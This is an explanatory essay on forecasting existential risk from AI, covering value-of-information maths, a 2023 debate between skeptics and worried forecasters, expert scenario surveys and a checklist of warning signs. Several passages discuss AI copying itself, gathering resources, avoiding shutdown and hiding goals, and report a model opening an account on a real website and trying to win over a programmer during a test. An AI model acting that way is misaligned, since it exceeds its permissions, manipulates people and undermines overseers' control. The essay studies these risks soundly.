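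The two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting estimate of 1 percent, and they do, since 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 is 1.0. If the average were higher, the skeptic would already have reason to raise the estimate. The same rule limits how often people can expect their estimates to rise sharply. For example, someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent cannot consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to later raising it above 1 percent.

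A question is of little use if its dramatic answer almost never comes. *Value of information* allows for this by weighting each possible shift by its probability:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

Here U is the catastrophe, C is a yes to the question, and D measures the shift from an old estimate *p* to a new one *q*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

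The measure uses logarithms, so a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for far more than a move from 15 to 15.1 percent. For the skeptic in the example, the question is worth about 9.5 percent as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

Likelihood ratios also show how much evidence separates the two sides. By the end of the study, the median skeptic gave a probability of 0.12 percent and the median worried participant gave 20 percent. Moving a person from 0.12 to 20 percent takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. Five observations with a ratio of 3.5 each would be more than enough if they were independent, but two reports of the same model misbehaving in the same way provide little more evidence than one.

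### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent. The worried group had AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

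For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued in an online forum. Every two weeks each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants then made forecasts on the most promising ones.

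The skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could state the other's best arguments well.

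People in other fields are also slow to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveys scholars who worked with an opponent on a disputed question. About 34 percent said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent that nobody had, and 41 percent that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the forecasters in 2023 had little except each other's arguments.

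The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Most of that would come from the worried becoming less worried if evaluators found nothing. The skeptic in the median pair, at 0.2 percent, would hardly move either way. The worried partner, at 22.9 percent, would rise to 30.5 percent if evaluators found these abilities and fall to 19.4 percent if they did not, so a positive finding would push the two further apart. Across the whole group, the median skeptic would go from 0.1 to 1 percent on a positive finding, but gave such a finding only a 1 percent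 chance.

Skeptics generally wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, to which worried participants gave more weight. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent, and the median skeptic's would not change.

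The two sides were closer about the long run. Asked whether AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being within a thousand years, the median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance and the median worried participant 40 percent. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study objected that its focus on extinction was confusing. This reader shared most of the worried group's views but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Some of the disagreement is therefore about when the harm would come and which harms to count.

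The study's conditional forecasts are shaky. In a ten-minute forecast, the median worried participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37 percent if the pair of escalating disasters happened. After about an hour's work on the same question, the median was 17 percent, so the group had gone from treating the disasters as a sign of danger to treating them as mildly reassuring. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the study, appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*, but the results still come from 22 people.

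Better forecasting questions may help. In a companion project on "conditional trees", the institute's researchers asked experts which events would change their view of AI risk and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters judged how informative such questions would be about human extinction from AI by 2100. The average expert-derived question due to be answered in 2030 was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The factor of nine is rough because there were only eight forecasters, and a question nine times as informative as a poor one can still provide little information about the risk.

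### The 2023 signs, three and a half years later

Most of the questions are about whether something will happen by 2030. In the table, each pair lists the skeptics' median first and the worried group's second.

| Sign, by 2030 | Chance given in 2023 | Risk estimate if it happens | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20%, 10% | 0.12%, 20% | Met |
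| AI seeks power, and its developers try to disable or destroy it | 5%, 30% | 0.2%, 30% | Partly met |
| Evaluators find AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1%, 25% | 1%, 25% | No such finding known |
| AI writes and deploys better AI without being asked | 2%, 10% | 0.21%, 30% | No known case |
| One AI field becomes 100 times more efficient within a month | 2%, 15% | 0.3%, 32% | Far off |
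| AI causes a disaster, then a worse one | 0.25%, 5% | 1.3%, 17% | No known case |

The behaviors that would count under the question about power-seeking include hacking and trying to manipulate people into acting on the AI's behalf. Claude Mythos 5 did something close to this in July 2026, when it opened an account on a real website and tried to win over a programmer. But the question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, and Anthropic's known response was to investigate.

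A skeptic could fairly call this the harmless version of the event, since the model was still trying to finish a test. Rosenberg and colleagues warn of this problem. People who expect dangerous AI picture an alarming case when they read such a question, while people who don't expect it picture one that meets the wording only technically. The two groups may then seem to disagree about what an event implies when they are imagining different events.

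We are further from seeing the other signs. Opening an account is at most a small case of acquiring resources, and it is not evidence that a model can copy itself or avoid being shut down. METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the recent speed-up in research at Anthropic, but people there asked for that work. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold gain takes about four years, not a month.

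### What experts think rapid progress adds

The LEAP panel approached the problem differently in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

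| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at intellectual and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30 percent in the slow scenario.

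For someone who shares these estimates, learning which scenario is coming true would be quite informative. If they give the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance and the slow one 80 percent, their overall estimate for 2100 is 3.6 percent. By the formula above, learning the scenario would be worth about 7 percent as much as a perfect oracle, which is in the same range as the participants' best questions in 2023. Single achievements, such as writing long programs without errors, mattered much less in that study. The LEAP scenario combines many abilities, including physical ones that skeptics thought would lag behind.

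The difference between 2 and 10 percent doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because a world with slow progress might also differ in other ways, for example if war or strict regulation had held AI back. The figures therefore don't show that a government could remove eight percentage points of risk by slowing AI down. They also don't show which link the experts think speed would affect most, or which of the two scenarios the world is in.

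Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, and the 2022 tournament did not show whose long-term estimates to trust. The table is better evidence of what would worry informed people than of how large the risk is.

### The Riemann proof as a warning sign

Only the mathematical sign from 2023 has clearly appeared. The question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture (a simple puzzle about whole numbers) or a still unsolved problem from either David Hilbert's 1900 list or the Millennium Prize list. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was on both lists, in November 2026.

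By their own forecasts, neither side should find this alarming. The median skeptic put the probability of existential catastrophe at 0.12 percent if such a solution came and 0.10 percent if it didn't, and for most skeptics the question had practically no value of information. The median worried participant put it at 20 percent if a solution came and about 24 percent if it didn't, so a solution would be slightly reassuring. The skeptics also gave a solution a 20 percent chance, compared with the worried group's 10 percent, so they forecast this question better, though a single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better in general.

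There are still reasons to treat the proof as a sign of danger. The participants spent only about ten minutes on the question, and may have imagined AI helping with an existing plan of attack some years after 2026. Many forecasters expected a proof in the 2030s, and such a large error is a reason to doubt their sense of how fast AI is advancing in general. The proof also gives people less reason to feel safe because an idea is missing, at least where a computer can check the answer.

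However, the proof is not evidence that AI will have harmful goals, that it could kill large numbers of people, or that society would fail to respond. The model worked on a problem a person wanted solved and produced something people could check. If it can do the same for alignment, the ability helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, which may be why people worried about AI expected to be slightly reassured.

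How much the proof should count therefore depends on what a person doubted. Someone who gave vastly superhuman AI a 30 percent chance because they thought machines could not have deep ideas might now give it 60 percent, which would double their estimate of the catastrophe. Someone already at 90 percent could raise that probability only slightly. The proof might also raise the probability a person gives LEAP's rapid scenario from 20 to 40 percent. With the panel's figures, that would raise their estimate for 2100 from 3.6 to 5.2 percent. These changes are worthwhile, but far smaller than the gap between the two groups in 2023, when their odds differed by a factor of about 208.

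### What should reassure the worried

People who think a catastrophe is likely should also be able to name evidence that would lower their estimate, and the participants in 2023 could. The worried participants' median estimate would drop to 2 percent if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in principle. It would drop to 8 percent if researchers built a capable language model that never describes violence, whatever the prompt, and had a theoretical explanation of why it never will. Several participants cared much more about the explanation than about the violence, because it would mean that researchers understood these models far better. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower the estimate to 9 percent, and a fall in AI investment to a quarter of its 2021 level would lower it to 10 percent.

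The participants gave each of these only a 5 to 12 percent chance. Reassurance is more likely to come from bad things not happening, but that is weaker evidence. If evaluators had found no self-copying, resource-gathering AI by 2030, the worried member of the median pair would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 22.9 to 19.4 percent. This person must think that evaluators would find no such AI in about 58 percent of the worlds headed for catastrophe and 72 percent of the others. Anyone who expects dangerous AI to hide its abilities, or to appear suddenly with a new design, will take even less comfort from a few years without warning signs. They should say so in advance, because the same view also rules out treating each year without warning signs as evidence that something is hidden.

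Some newer kinds of evidence would be more useful than silence. Fixes for known failures such as deception would support the view that alignment is an engineering problem if they still worked after much more training. The claim that AI forms lasting hidden goals would become less likely if models behaved equally well in tests and in real work over long periods, and researchers could show that the models had not distinguished between the two. Effective government action would also count, since policy changes shifted the views of three of the worried participants in 2023.

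### How committing in advance can fail

People can change what they count as evidence after the event. A skeptic who once said that machines would never find deep proofs may now say that mathematics was always the easy case. Someone worried about AI may treat the Riemann proof as confirmation even though they would have said in 2023 that such a proof shouldn't change much. Writing down the criteria beforehand helps prevent this. LEAP also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds, and the median expert gave it a 50 percent chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the question covered only first releases and both models were already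 out.

Forecasters also have to write down which way an event should move their estimate, or both sides could claim the event as proof. In 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants what it would mean for the risk of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. Ten thought this would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

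Evidence is unlikely to change minds when everyone expected it. In 2023 both groups thought it likely, at 65 and 70 percent, that AI would reliably write long programs without errors by 2030. The first serious accident may not change minds either. LEAP's median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Such an accident would be shocking, but it would be poor evidence of a coming catastrophe if it is about as likely in a world that avoids one.

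The most serious failure is a warning that comes too late to use. The LEAP experts gave even odds that the first such event, if it happens at all, will come by 2035. Allowing for the chance that it never happens, that implies about a 31 percent chance by then. If powerful AI turns out to need a new idea and there is a large overhang, the harm could follow the convincing demonstration within months. A skeptic who waits for proof that AI can copy itself and resist shutdown may get it too late to do much about it.

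Justifying precautions should take weaker evidence than changing a skeptic's mind about the risk. Some of the skeptics in 2023 took this view. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent. So people may agree on safeguards even when their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred.

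People are also bad at predicting what will change their minds. The worried participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, but several later lowered those estimates because governments were paying attention. People therefore need to revise their lists of signs from time to time, ideally before the next surprise as well as after it.

### A checklist

1. Write down the harm and the date. Extinction by 2100 and the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 need separate estimates.
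2. Give each link a probability, assuming the earlier links hold. The link with the lowest probability is usually the one to collect evidence on.
3. Decide whether the doubt is about engineering or a missing idea. For engineering, choose a demonstration or a trend. For a missing idea, choose a partial version of it or a measure of how often AI makes such discoveries.
4. For each sign, set a threshold, a deadline and someone to decide whether it has appeared. If possible, choose someone whom a person on the other side also trusts.
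5. Estimate how likely the sign is if the catastrophe is coming and if it isn't. Drop it if the two figures are about the same.
6. Write down the new estimate for a yes and for a no, and check that they average out to the present one.
7. Include at least one sign that would lower the estimate and one that would raise it. As CSET recommends, also record how strong the evidence is on each side.
8. Choose an earlier, weaker sign that would be enough to start precautions, and say what those precautions are.

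For the four links that divided the groups in 2023, the entries might look like this:

| Link | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI repeatedly invents training methods as good as the best human ones | Reliability on long, messy work stalls for years despite heavy spending |
| Harmful goals | A model pursues a hidden aim across unrelated tasks | Models behave equally well for years in tests and in real work they cannot tell apart |
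| Means of mass death | Someone produces a costed plan for a technology that could kill everyone | Protective masks and clean indoor air become common enough to stop an unknown pathogen |
| Society's response | A serious AI disaster leads to no effective action, and a worse one follows | Governments stop a dangerous release in time, and developers comply |
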